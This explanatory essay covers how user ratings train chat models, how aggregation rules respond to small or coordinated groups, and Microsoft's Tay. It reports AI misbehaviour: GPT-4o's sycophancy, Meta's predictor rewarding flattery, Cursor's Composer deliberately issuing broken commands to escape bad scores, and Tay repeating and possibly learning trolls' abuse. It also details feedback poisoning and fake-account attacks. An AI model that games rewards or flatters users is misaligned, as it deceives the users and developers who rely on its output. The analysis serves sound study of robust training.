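# Sensitivity to small groups and vulnerability to coordinated manipulation in AI feedback systems

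## How user feedback changes an AI system, and the two ways it can fail

An AI feedback system uses people's reactions to a model's output to change the model. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all have one. Users rate answers, choose between them, report them or argue with them, and the company may train later versions of the model on this feedback. Because most users share the same underlying model, one user's complaint about an answer can change the answers other users later receive.

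A system's sensitivity is how much its result changes when a small group changes its feedback. A sensitive system can respond to a moral objection that most users do not yet share, but a few organised people can also steer it, as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay did in 2016. An insensitive system is harder to steer, but it may never respond to the objection.

### Kinds of feedback

The most common form of feedback is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down under an answer, which takes the user a second and doesn't record their reason. In a comparison, the user sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Users can also report an answer as harmful or broken, usually by choosing from a menu of categories and sometimes by adding a written comment. Google's *Feedback* policy for AI Studio, its tool for people who build on its models, covers ratings, comments and preference votes.

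Users also give feedback in the messages they type. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, sorted this feedback into praise and four types of response to an unsatisfactory answer: rephrasing the request, pointing out an error, pointing it out with a correction, and asking for something missing. In 109 conversations that they labelled message by message, feedback made up more than half of what users wrote in later turns, and praise was rare.

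Praise was also an imperfect sign of quality. The requests that drew it were slightly more toxic than a random sample, partly because users praised a model for answering requests it should have refused. When Liu and colleagues trained small models to favour answers that had earned praise and avoid those that had drawn complaints, the results were mixed. With data from one chat collection, one model's score rose from 3.09 to 3.88 on a benchmark of short questions, while another model's score fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a harder benchmark.

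### One rating, from click to release

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta, gives the fullest recent description of the whole process by which user feedback changes a model. It documents fifteen versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Suppose a user gives one character's answer a thumbs-up.

Meta logs the conversation along with millions of others. Software removes material that fails privacy and safety checks, then converts each remaining text into a list of numbers and thins out near-duplicates, which are texts with similar numbers. Further limits keep any single character below 3 per cent of the sample. The thinning is meant to save work, but it also reduces a hundred messages that say much the same thing to a few, whether they come from a copied script or from a hundred people with the same grievance.

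Trained annotators then read conversations from the sample and judge which of two possible answers is more engaging. Their choices train a reward model, which learns from comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B).

Equal scores give 50 per cent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the annotators' choices.

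A user's thumbs-up or thumbs-down becomes one of many labels used to train a second, smaller model, which predicts how likely an answer is to earn a thumbs-up. From then on, the developer uses these predictions in place of users' own ratings. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate answers, the scoring models rank them, and the best one enters the training set if its score is high enough.

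Preference tuning then trains the chat model further on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers, either directly or through a reward model. In the reinforcement-learning part, the chat model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and each adjustment makes high-scoring answers more likely. Meta tests the new version against the old one for a week, typically with 10 per cent of traffic on each, and releases it to everyone if it does well.

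An aggregation rule is a procedure that turns many people's feedback into one result. Averages and medians are aggregation rules, and so is a trained reward model, though nobody can read its rule directly. The scoring models in Meta's pipeline take in the conversation and the answer, but not who gave the rating or why.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had decided that something was wrong and had changed the standing instructions the model receives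 before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added one based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and noted that one default personality cannot suit 500 million weekly users. Both accounts are the company's own diagnosis, made within days, and in the longer one OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

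According to OpenAI, ordinary people clicked on answers they liked, and their combined clicks helped produce a model that the company judged bad for them. Nobody had to coordinate the clicks for this to happen.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because standard evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers are an imperfect example of an ignored minority, since they were staff whose job was to object, several were worried about tone and style, and none had explicitly flagged sycophancy. Still, OpenAI had asked for their concerns, which were vague but correct, and it gave more weight to the favourable aggregate results.

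### What developers say about ratings now

OpenAI still trains on user feedback. The March 2026 version of OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out. If someone who has opted out rates an answer, OpenAI may use that entire conversation for training.

Other companies have similar rules. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that when someone gives a thumbs rating in its consumer products, Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may train models on it. Anthropic doesn't train on business customers' conversations by default, but it may train on those that users rate. According to Google's *What happens when you send feedback*, Google doesn't use content from Gemini Notebook, a research tool, to directly train its foundation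 models unless the user gives feedback. For Workspace and education accounts, it doesn't do so even then.

Rating a response in these products therefore also gives the company permission to train on the conversation. People who rate responses add their conversations to a pool that many other users have stayed out of, so the pool may not resemble users as a whole. But the company may never train on a given rating, and the permission doesn't show how much one rating counts.

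Anthropic separates feedback from the user's ID before using it. This protects the privacy of people who complain, but if nothing else links the ratings, it also makes it harder to tell fifty complainants from one person with fifty accounts.

The technical reports give more detail on how much weight user feedback gets, and their conclusions differ. Nie and colleagues concluded that models that predict user signals were unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning. People tended to give a thumbs-up to final answers but not to clarifying questions, which taught the predictor to favour long answers. They also gave one at the end of a chat, during an exchange of pleasantries, which taught it to favour flattery. Meta now uses predicted thumbs-ups only as an extra score when ranking candidate training answers. The report appeared in March 2026 but evaluates versions released in 2024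 and early 2025.

In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, updates its model Composer. Cursor turns users' responses into reward signals, retrains the model, runs regression tests and releases a new version as often as every five hours. They also report that Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model had issued an invalid command. Because a discarded example could never earn a bad score, the model learned to issue broken commands deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

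### Terms, and what counts as a moral insight

Several words for group behaviour and for defences against it recur in this subject, and people often use them loosely.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Coordinated feedback | Feedback that people or accounts give on a shared plan, whether they are sincere or not |
| Manipulation | Feedback that someone gives to steer the result by misrepresenting their judgement, number or identity |
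| Brigading | An organised group arriving together from elsewhere to vote, rate or report |
| Review bombing | A sudden mass of negative reviews, usually after a dispute |
| Poisoning | Supplying training data or ratings chosen to make a model learn something its developer does not want |
| Fake-account attack | One actor posing as many people; computer scientists call it a Sybil attack |
| Robust aggregation | Aggregation designed to limit the harm that a fraction of bad contributors can do |
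| Strategyproof | Said of a rule under which nobody gains by misreporting a preference |

Users can coordinate without manipulating the system. For example, members of a patients' group who agree to report an answer that offends them all are not misrepresenting anything. A single user can also manipulate the system alone by marking a good answer as dangerous out of spite.

A minority moral insight is a well-supported judgement that something is wrong, held by few people at the time. A judgement is well-supported if it holds up when people get the facts right, listen to those affected by the conduct, and compare the case with others they have already decided. This definition avoids the word "true" so that both moral realists and anti-realists can use it. Realists, who think some things are wrong regardless of anyone's attitudes, can treat the support as evidence of a moral fact. Anti-realists,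 who deny that there are such facts, can treat it as showing what people's own commitments require once factual errors and inconsistencies are removed. A judgement gains no support from being held by few people, and many moral judgements are unpopular because they are bad.

Some wrongs go unreported because they have no name. A name lets people recognise what happened to them as part of a pattern, find others it has happened to, and explain it to those who haven't experienced it. Before the phrase "sexual harassment" came into use in the 1970s, people who were harassed could do little of this. Those who suffer an unnamed wrong may have little influence over the common vocabulary, and everyone else has little reason to coin a word for it.

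Feedback forms make it even harder to detect a harm that has no name yet. A menu of report categories lists the harms the developer already knows about, and a thumbs-down for such a harm looks the same as a thumbs-down for a dull answer.

### Drowning a few people, or arming a few people

Suppose a thousand users rate an answer, and ten of them rightly object that it demeans people like them. In a simple average, the answer still has 99 per cent approval. To avoid overlooking such objections, the developer counts each one ten times. The objectors now make up about 9 per cent of the weighted total, which may be enough for someone to review the answer. But ten people who dislike the answer for partisan reasons would get the same extra weight if they had learned to phrase their complaints as this kind of objection.

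The basic tension is that aggregation can leave a few people who are right with little influence, but giving them more weight also gives more weight to anyone who can imitate them. Better ways of telling the two groups apart would ease the problem. Weighting alone cannot distinguish them, because the rule is based only on what people submit and not on why they submit it.

The size of the effect depends on the design, and a published Meta experiment shows how much one setting can matter. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict when a user of the Meta AI chatbot would put a heart on an answer. Only about 0.1 per cent of the chatbot's messages got one, so a model trained on the raw mix could be right 99.9 per cent of the time by predicting that no message would get a heart. To avoid this, the researchers used a million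 training examples and raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent. Every answer without a heart counted as a zero, so the training data did not distinguish users hurt by an answer from users who were merely busy.

They then trained three versions of the chatbot, all with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, but with a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on predicted hearts. In a live trial, the 0.1 version drew 9.7 per cent more hearts than the version with no weight on them, and the 0.3 version drew 28 per cent more. Helpfulness scores also fell further in the 0.3 version than in the 0.1 version, and heavy optimisation for hearts could produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Han and colleagues say user feedback is occasionally adversarial. They left adversarial examples in the training data and relied on the separate safety reward to limit their effect.

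The trial measured how far hearts from users in general could move the model, not how far a small group could. But if a group can act only through hearts, the weight given to hearts limits its influence, whether helpful or harmful. The speed of updates also matters. Meta's week-long comparison gives people time to notice problems with a new version before most users get it. A five-hour cycle like Cursor's gives them much less time, though it also lets the company release a fix the same day.

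## Sensitivity: how far a small group can move the result

A formula makes the definition of sensitivity exact. If *f* is the aggregation rule, *x* is the list of everyone's ratings and *k* is the size of the small group, then

S(k) = the largest possible value of |f(x′) − f(x)|,

where x′ is any list that differs from x in at most k ratings. The value depends on the rule, on the size of the group and on how everyone else has rated. The same thirty people can therefore have no effect on one answer and decide what happens to another.

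### One answer, a thousand ratings

Suppose 1,000 users rate an answer from 0 to 10, and all of them give it 8. Then 30 of them notice that the answer demeans people like them and change their ratings to 0, while the other 970 keep theirs.

The mean falls from 8 to 7.76, since (970 × 8 + 30 × 0) / 1,000 = 7.76. The median, the middle rating when all are sorted, stays at 8. A trimmed mean discards a fixed share of ratings at each end and averages the rest. Cutting 5 per cent at each end removes the 50 lowest ratings, including all 30 zeros, so the trimmed mean also stays at 8.

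A fourth rule sorts the raters into groups and scores the answer by the average rating in the group that likes it least. If the 30 count as a group, the score falls from 8 to 0. The 30 raters can move the score by 0.24 under the mean, 0 under the median and the trimmed mean, and 8 under the lowest group average.

Suppose the system has to choose between this answer and a second one, which the 970 rate 6 and the 30 rate 7. The second answer has a mean of 6.03 and a median of 6, so it loses under the first three rules, but it wins under the fourth, 6 to 0. Under the fourth rule, each of the 970 therefore gets an answer they rate 2 points lower, and each of the 30 gets one they rate 7 points higher.

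Statisticians also use the breakdown point, which is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far. If the scale had no limits, one rater could drag the mean as low as they liked, so its breakdown point is a single rater. The median's breakdown point is half of all raters. The trimmed mean's is just over 5 per cent, because the fifty-first extreme rating is not trimmed.

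| Rule | 30 people give 0 | One person gives 0 from 30 accounts | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 7.76 | 7.76 | One rater (0.1%) |
| Median | 8 | 8 | Half the raters |
| Mean after cutting 5% at each end | 8 | 8 | Just over 5% |
| Lowest group average | 0 | 0 | One rater (0.1%) |

A scale from 0 to 10 limits how extreme a rating can be, so the mean is safer in practice than its breakdown point suggests. Thirty zeros lowered this answer's mean by 0.24 points. The median's high breakdown point also has a drawback, because the answer's median would still be 8 if 499 of the 1,000 raters gave it 0.

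The third column of the table shows the outputs if one person runs all 30 accounts. None of them change, because each rule works from the list of ratings, which is the same. If the developer knew this and counted that person once, there would be 971 ratings and a mean of 7.99. Setting a minimum group size under the fourth rule wouldn't help, since 30 accounts meet any minimum that 30 honest people meet.

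### What preference tuning does with an objection

Most preference tuning uses comparisons instead of scores out of ten. The formula given earlier, which turns the difference between two answers' scores into a predicted probability, is called the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose 970 of the 1,000 raters choose the first answer above and 30 choose the second. Training then moves the scores apart until the predicted probability of choosing the first is 0.97, which happens at a lead of ln(0.97 / 0.03), or about 3.48 points. At this stage the reward model still reflects the objection, because a unanimous vote would have pushed the lead higher.

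The objection mostly no longer applies in the next stage, when the chat model learns to give high-scoring answers. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the model's starting behaviour. If the starting model gives the two answers equally often, the best trade-off between score and penalty gives the first answer e^(d/β) times as often as the second, where d is the first answer's lead in score and β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the second answer appears 3 per cent of the time, which matches the vote. With β at 0.5, it appears about 0.1 per cent of the time, and with no penalty it never appears.

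Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when there are more than two answers, Bradley–Terry training ranks them by Borda count, an old voting rule. In their version, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to the others in the set. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. When training is complete, each answer's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, must equal its observed wins. An answer with a higher score has more predicted wins, so it must also have more observed wins.

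The proof assumes unlimited data, equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, and a reward model that can give each answer any score. Real training data don't meet these conditions exactly. In *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) also cite a result that training agrees with the majority on every pair if only one person judges each pair. Thirty objectors among 1,000 raters lose in either case. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that preference training works as a voting rule even when its designers mean to stay neutral.

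The Borda count also limits how much the strength of any one person's feelings can affect the result, since the most anyone can do against an answer is rank it last. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. To put numbers on the example, suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 point of benefit when the chatbot mentions the grant, and 20 per cent gain 20 points. Mentioning it loses the vote four to one, even though it brings an average gain of 3.2 points per user.

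More data would not solve this problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, however many it has, because a comparison doesn't record how strongly anyone feels. A developer could ask users how strongly they feel, but users could exaggerate. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

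They propose a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer, so that a wide range can alert the developer to disagreement among raters. They tested it on comparisons in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. When they trained the model on only one kind of judgement, the content of the answers explained 89 per cent of the variation in scores for one kind and 77 per cent for the other. When they mixed the two, it explained 53 per cent. The drop showed that something unrecorded was dividing the raters, but not what it was.

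An objection can also have no effect on the reward model. The model first converts each answer into a list of numbers, called features, and must give the same score to any two answers with the same features. If only the 30 objectors can tell a demeaning phrase from a harmless one, and the features don't capture the difference, the model cannot learn from their complaint. Dong and colleagues showed that richer features reduce this loss but can expose more contradictions among the raters. For example, no set of scores can reproduce all three results if two-thirds of raters prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two-thirds prefer answer 2 to answer 3, and two-thirds prefer answer 3 to answer 1.

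### Near ties

The 30 objectors have so little influence on preference tuning because the other 970 raters agree with each other. If the raters split 501 to 499 and the developer applies no penalty, the trained model always gives the first answer. If two of the 501 change their minds, it always gives the second. Kim and colleagues use a near tie like this to argue that ordinary preference tuning is both unrepresentative and unstable.

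On the website Chatbot Arena, visitors compare answers from two unnamed models, and a Bradley–Terry model can turn their votes into a ranking. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing two votes, 0.003 per cent of the total, changed which of two GPT-4 versions came first. In both votes, a visitor with a programming question had preferred a much smaller model's answer to the second-placed GPT-4 version's. The researchers searched for the votes whose removal would matter most, so someone adding votes without that knowledge would probably need more. The result is also about ranking models rather than training them, but both use the same method to score comparisons.

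### Serving the group that is worst off

The most direct remedy for an ignored minority is to train the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for this. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of preference tuning with a reward model, and "MaxMin" means maximizing the lowest group's score.

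The method starts with several reward models and assigns each user to the one that best predicts that user's choices. It then retrains each reward model on its own users' data, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Next, it trains the chat model in rounds, each time finding the group whose reward model gives the chat model's answers the lowest average score and adjusting the chat model to raise that score. The developer doesn't need to know anyone's age, religion or nationality, because the groups are based on ratings.

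To show why one reward model isn't enough, the researchers used GPT-4 to imitate two groups of users with different tastes, and varied their relative sizes. When the groups were equal, a single reward model correctly predicted one group's choices 70 per cent of the time. When the other group was ten times as large, accuracy for that first group fell to 42 per cent, which is worse than chance. Accuracy for the majority was about 72 per cent.

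They then trained chat models and had GPT-4 compare the answers with those of the original model on 50 test prompts. For one pair of groups, a chat model trained with the ten-to-one reward model won 55 per cent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 per cent by the minority's. The MaxMin model won 57.5 and 60 per cent respectively. It did better for both groups, which suggests that their tastes were compatible. In a smaller experiment, 80 per cent of the simulated raters wanted cheerful film reviews and 20 per cent wanted short ones. A review can easily be both, but many moral disputes allow no such compromise. The test of the sorting step used two groups of equal size, so it doesn't show that the method could find 30 people among 1,000.

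If the method did identify the coordinated accounts as a group, 30 of them would have as much influence over the lowest score as 300, and they would have all the influence while their group's score was the lowest. Thirty accounts that rate from one script would also be easy to group because their choices are so consistent. Chakraborty and colleagues designed the method to represent diverse preferences and did not test it against fake users.

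A developer can also choose a rule between the average and the minimum. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues describe rules that maximise total benefit while limiting the harm to any person or group, and they show that protecting the worst-off is a special case. In the running example, the developer could pick the answer with the highest mean among those that no group rates below 3 on average. The second answer would win because the 30 rate the first at 0. A group whose average is safely above 3 affects the result only through the mean, but a few raters who can pull a group's average below 3 can veto an answer.

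### Giving each group its share

Proportional rules give a group influence according to its size. The simplest, random dictatorship, picks one rater at random and gives that person's favourite answer. If 970 raters favour one answer and 30 favour another, the system gives the first answer 97 per cent of the time and the second 3 per cent. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the rule is also strategyproof in a model of AI training.

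Random dictatorship requires the developer to know how many people rank each answer first, and pooled comparisons don't always reveal this. Kim and colleagues give an example with three answers. In one population, a third of raters rank them 1-2-3, a third 2-1-3 and a third 3-1-2. In another, two-thirds rank them 1-2-3 and one-third 3-2-1. In both populations, answer 1 beats each of the others by two to one, and answer 2 beats answer 3 by the same margin. But a third of the first population ranks answer 2 first, while nobody in the second does.

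They therefore study how close to proportional a method can get using comparisons alone. They set out two axioms, which are conditions that a good rule should meet. In both, w is the share of raters who rank an answer first, and π is the probability that the trained model gives that answer.

Population-proportional alignment requires that π ≥ α × w for every answer, where α is greater than 0 and at most 1. If α is 1, each group gets its exact share. If α is 0.5, each group gets at least half its share. α may differ from one population to another.

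Population-bounded manipulability limits what a group can gain by lying about its rankings. Whatever the group reports, the probability π of its favourite answer must satisfy π ≤ γ₁ × w + γ₂, where w is the group's share of the population, γ₁ > 0 and γ₁ + γ₂ = 1. A group can therefore raise this probability to 1 only if it includes everyone.

Ordinary preference tuning fails both conditions for any choice of constants. It fails the first because the winning answer takes everything, leaving the other groups with nothing. Kim and colleagues illustrate the second failure with a population in which 30 per cent rank three answers 1-2-3, 45 per cent rank them 2-1-3 and 25 per cent rank them 3-1-2. If everyone is honest, answer 1 wins the Borda count by 1.30 to 1.20, with answer 3 on 0.50. If the 45 per cent falsely rank answer 1 last, its score drops to 0.85 and answer 2 wins with 1.20, although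 fewer than half the raters prefer it most. Nash learning, an alternative that looks for a mix of answers that no other mix can beat, also fails both conditions.

Random dictatorship meets both conditions but needs information that comparisons don't supply. Kim and colleagues propose a method based on each answer's worst result against any single opponent. If an answer gets 20 per cent of the vote against its toughest opponent, at most 20 per cent of raters can rank it first, because anyone who ranks it first would choose it in every comparison. The method uses these upper limits as estimates of the groups' sizes and gives each answer with a probability proportional to its limit. The limits are exact when there are two answers, so the example again comes out at 97 and 3 per cent, but they become less reliable when there are more. Kim and colleagues prove that no method using comparisons alone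 can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share in every population, where M is the number of answers, so with ten answers the guarantee can be no higher than a fifth of each group's share.

The method also satisfies the second axiom, but the general limit on manipulation is ½ × (w + 1), where w is the group's share. This limit is weak for small groups, since it allows a group of 3 per cent to raise its favourite to 51.5 per cent. The paper also gives a tighter limit that depends on how the favourite does in its comparisons, and in the two-answer example this limit is exactly 3 per cent. It is further above the group's share when few people rank an answer first but many prefer it to each of the alternatives.

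Kim and colleagues tested the proportional method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. Under ordinary preference tuning, raters would prefer the recommendation to a random one 78 per cent of the time, but the worst-served group received none of its fair share. Under the proportional method, raters would prefer the recommendation 60 per cent of the time, and the worst-served group received 49 per cent of its share. A setting that favours popular answers gradually moved the proportional method's results towards those of ordinary tuning. When one group misreported its rankings, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under ordinary tuning, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method at a middle setting.

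The results for language models were less clear. The researchers trained a small model on simulated raters' favourite colours and compared the proportional method with direct preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. The worst-served group received 9 per cent of its share under the proportional method and almost nothing under direct preference optimisation. On general instructions, with one simulated group four times as large as the other, the worst-served group received 50 and 38 per cent respectively when the groups differed over style, and 14 and 13 per cent when they differed over the expected level of expertise. These tests measured representation and popularity, so the only evidence on manipulation comes from the tests on films.

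Proportionality makes sense for preferences about colours and films, where nobody is wrong, but even perfect proportionality would be an odd response to a moral objection. If the 30 objectors are right that an answer demeans people, a proportional system still gives that answer in 97 of every 100 conversations. If they are malicious, it gives their preferred answer in 3 of every 100.

### Adding a hundred fake accounts

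The second axiom covers a group that lies about its rankings while its share of the raters stays fixed, but fake accounts increase that share. Suppose someone adds 100 fake accounts that choose the second answer, as the 30 do. The group now appears to be 130 of 1,100 raters, so its apparent share rises from 3 to 11.8 per cent. A proportional rule then gives the second answer 11.8 per cent of the time, and the general limit on manipulation rises from 51.5 to 55.9 per cent. The mathematical guarantee still holds for the 1,100 accounts, but it protects the real users only if the developer has counted them correctly. Proof of personhood is meant to make that count accurate by checking that each account belongs to a different person.

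The other rules respond differently to the same attack. If the 100 accounts also rate the first answer at 0, its mean falls to 7.05 while its median stays at 8. The trimmed mean, which the original 30 accounts couldn't change, drops to 7.39 because zeros now make up more than 5 per cent of the ratings and trimming no longer removes them all. The lowest group average was already 0, so it doesn't change.

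Under ordinary preference tuning without a penalty, the attacker has no effect at this point, because 970 raters still outnumber 130. The attacker would need 941 fake accounts to win the comparison, and would then control the answer completely. Under a proportional rule, every fake account has some effect, but a narrow majority doesn't give the attacker complete control.

### Subjects on which few people give feedback

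In all these examples, a thousand people rated the same answer, but some subjects attract very little feedback. Suppose only 40 people rate a chatbot's answer about the customs of a small religion, including the same 30 objectors. If the objectors give it 0 and the other ten give it 8, the mean is 2, the median is 0 and the trimmed mean is about 1.8. The objectors would also win a comparison by three to one. They would make up only 0.0003 per cent of ten million ratings of the chatbot as a whole, so an overall figure would not reveal how much they affect the result for this answer.

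Numbers this small are plausible. In the Meta experiment by Han and colleagues, users put a heart on about one message in a thousand. At that rate, a subject that came up in 10,000 messages would get about ten hearts, and 30 accounts giving one each would outnumber them three to one. Rules meant to keep a sample varied can increase the effect. Meta limits how much of its training sample can come from any single AI character, which gives conversations with less popular characters a larger share of the sample.

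A reward model offers some protection against manipulation by a small group because it also learns from ratings on other topics. If millions of ratings have taught it that insults are bad, thirty accounts that praise insults to one small religion may not overcome this. But this also makes it harder for honest objectors to change the model's judgment when what they know about a topic contradicts the general pattern.

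On an obscure subject, the few people who respond may be the only ones who know enough to judge the answer, so their large influence can be an advantage. But having so few respondents also makes these subjects the easiest to attack. A developer could ignore feedback on a subject until, say, 200 people have rated answers about it. That would stop a person with 30 accounts, but a community with only 150 members who use the chatbot could not reach the threshold by itself.

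## Manipulation: Tay and the poisoning of ratings

A community of 150 people and one person with 150 accounts can send a developer the same ratings. Only the person with 150 accounts is manipulating the system, because manipulation means steering the result by misrepresenting one's judgement, one's identity or how many people are rating.

### What a manipulator misrepresents

Users misrepresent their judgement when their rating differs from what they think of the answer. This includes exaggeration, such as giving an answer 0 out of 10 when they think it deserves 5, because everyone else is giving it 8. The 45 per cent of raters in the earlier Borda example also misrepresented their judgement when they falsely ranked their favourite's main rival last. Plenty of ordinary raters probably do this now and then, so manipulation in this sense isn't always sinister.

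A person who gives their honest opinion from 30 accounts still misrepresents how many people hold it, because the developer counts it 30 times.

When a developer pays special attention to certain people, outsiders who pose as them can hide a real complaint or invent a false one. Suppose a developer asks members of a small religion to rate an answer about their customs, and 30 members give it 0. If 90 outsiders claim to be members and give it 8, the group's average rises from 0 to 6, and the developer may conclude that most members are content.

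The definition also requires an intention to steer the result, which separates manipulation from careless feedback. A user who hits the wrong button, or gives a thumbs-up to a friendly goodbye without thinking, sends a misleading rating but isn't trying to change the model. Slips like these mostly cancel out in a large sample if they are random, but not if they share a cause. Meta found that thumbs-ups at the end of chats had led its predictor to favour flattery. Careless feedback can do as much damage as manipulation, but a developer can often fix it by changing the feedback form or working out what a click usually means.

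Honest lobbyists, like the patients' group mentioned earlier, intend to steer the system but don't misrepresent anything. The group's members may make up an unusually large share of the raters, but each rating is still one person's real opinion. If they followed an organiser's instructions to rate answers they hadn't read, that would be misrepresentation, because a rating implies that the rater has judged the answer.

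Whether someone is manipulating the system doesn't depend on whether their cause is good. Someone who opens 30 accounts to report a demeaning answer is manipulating the system, even though the objection is sound. A bigot who gives sincere ratings from a single account isn't manipulating the system, though the developer may have good reasons to disregard those ratings. A developer who catches a manipulator learns that some ratings are unreliable, but the complaint could still be right.

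### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot for Americans aged 18 to 24, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay wrote in the style of a teenage girl, and Microsoft called it an experiment in "conversational understanding". According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, and planned to have it learn more language patterns from the people who talked to it. Fortune (2016) quoted the company's pitch: "The more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets."

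Microsoft had expected some abuse. Peter Lee, the head of its research arm, wrote in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016) that the company had built in a lot of filtering, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested the bot. It then chose Twitter because it wanted many more people to talk to Tay.

For the first few hours Tay posted banter and weak jokes. Then it began to post racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages, some praising Hitler. Microsoft suspended the account within a day. In its first 16 hours Tay posted more than 95,000 tweets, about 100 a minute, so staff could not have read them all before they went out.

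In its first public statement, Microsoft attributed some inappropriate responses to Tay's learning and said it was making adjustments. On Thursday 24 March, in an email quoted in eWeek's *Microsoft ‘Deeply Sorry’ for Tay’s Twitter Rants* (2016), a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users "to abuse Tay's commenting skills". On Friday, Lee apologised and attributed the tweets to "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. He wrote that Microsoft had made a critical oversight and took full responsibility for it, and that Tay would return only when the company was confident it could better anticipate malicious intent.

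### What Tay learned and what it only repeated

Lee confirmed that only some of Tay's users had taken part in the attack, and that they had coordinated to exploit a specific weakness. He didn't name them or describe the weakness. Vanian (2016), in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*, noted at the time that Lee had not elaborated on the oversight.

The journalist Vanian wrote that many of the pranksters came from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. Three years later, IEEE Spectrum reported that a post on 4chan had linked to Tay's account and urged readers to flood it with abuse. Reporters could check a post on a public board, so this part of the story is probably right. But none of these accounts gives the number of people who took part, so the Tay case provides no figure for how small a group can be and still steer a system.

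According to the usual account of the weakness, when a user typed "repeat after me", Tay posted whatever the user typed next. IEEE Spectrum describes this as a function that Microsoft had built into Tay, but Lee's post doesn't mention it. If this was the weakness he meant, a single user could make Tay post any sentence, and the attackers needed a group only to produce a lot of them. Each such tweet was as sensitive to one person as it could be, though that person might have had no effect on Tay's conversations with everyone else.

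That depends on whether Tay also learned from what users told it to repeat. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and found that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed, while some of the stranger ones had come unprompted. PCWorld reported only that many people believed Tay would add the phrases it repeated to its vocabulary, but IEEE Spectrum stated as fact that Tay had internalised some of the trolls' language.

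The Verge and IEEE Spectrum both cited an exchange in which a user asked Tay whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that he had learned totalitarianism from Adolf Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". Nobody in that conversation had dictated the sentence, so Tay could produce offensive material without the repeat function. But the exchange doesn't show where the sentence came from, because Tay had trained on public data before its launch, and a system that combines phrases from such data could connect atheism, totalitarianism and Hitler without trolls teaching it to. To prove that Tay learned from the attack, someone would have to show that a phrase one user had taught it later appeared in replies to other people and wasn't already in the earlier data. The tweets alone can't provide that evidence, though Microsoft's logs might.

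Security researchers have classified the case as poisoning anyway. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems, states that the attack poisoned Tay's training data. It cites Lee's post and the IEEE Spectrum article, but the claim appears only in the article, so the entry adds no evidence of its own.

Tay also fits the definition of manipulation less neatly than its reputation suggests. None of these accounts mentions one person posing as many. Users who typed "repeat after me" were giving a command, not stating an opinion. Users who chatted abusively in the hope that Tay would copy them come closer to manipulation, because Microsoft wanted to learn how young people really talk and these users were putting on a performance. Some of them may have meant what they wrote, which would make them sincere as well as coordinated and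 harmful, but Microsoft had good reason to stop them either way.

### XiaoIce and Zo

Before Tay, Microsoft had launched another public chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in May 2014. XiaoIce had some 40 million users when Lee wrote his post. He said its success had led the company to try something similar in "a radically different cultural environment".

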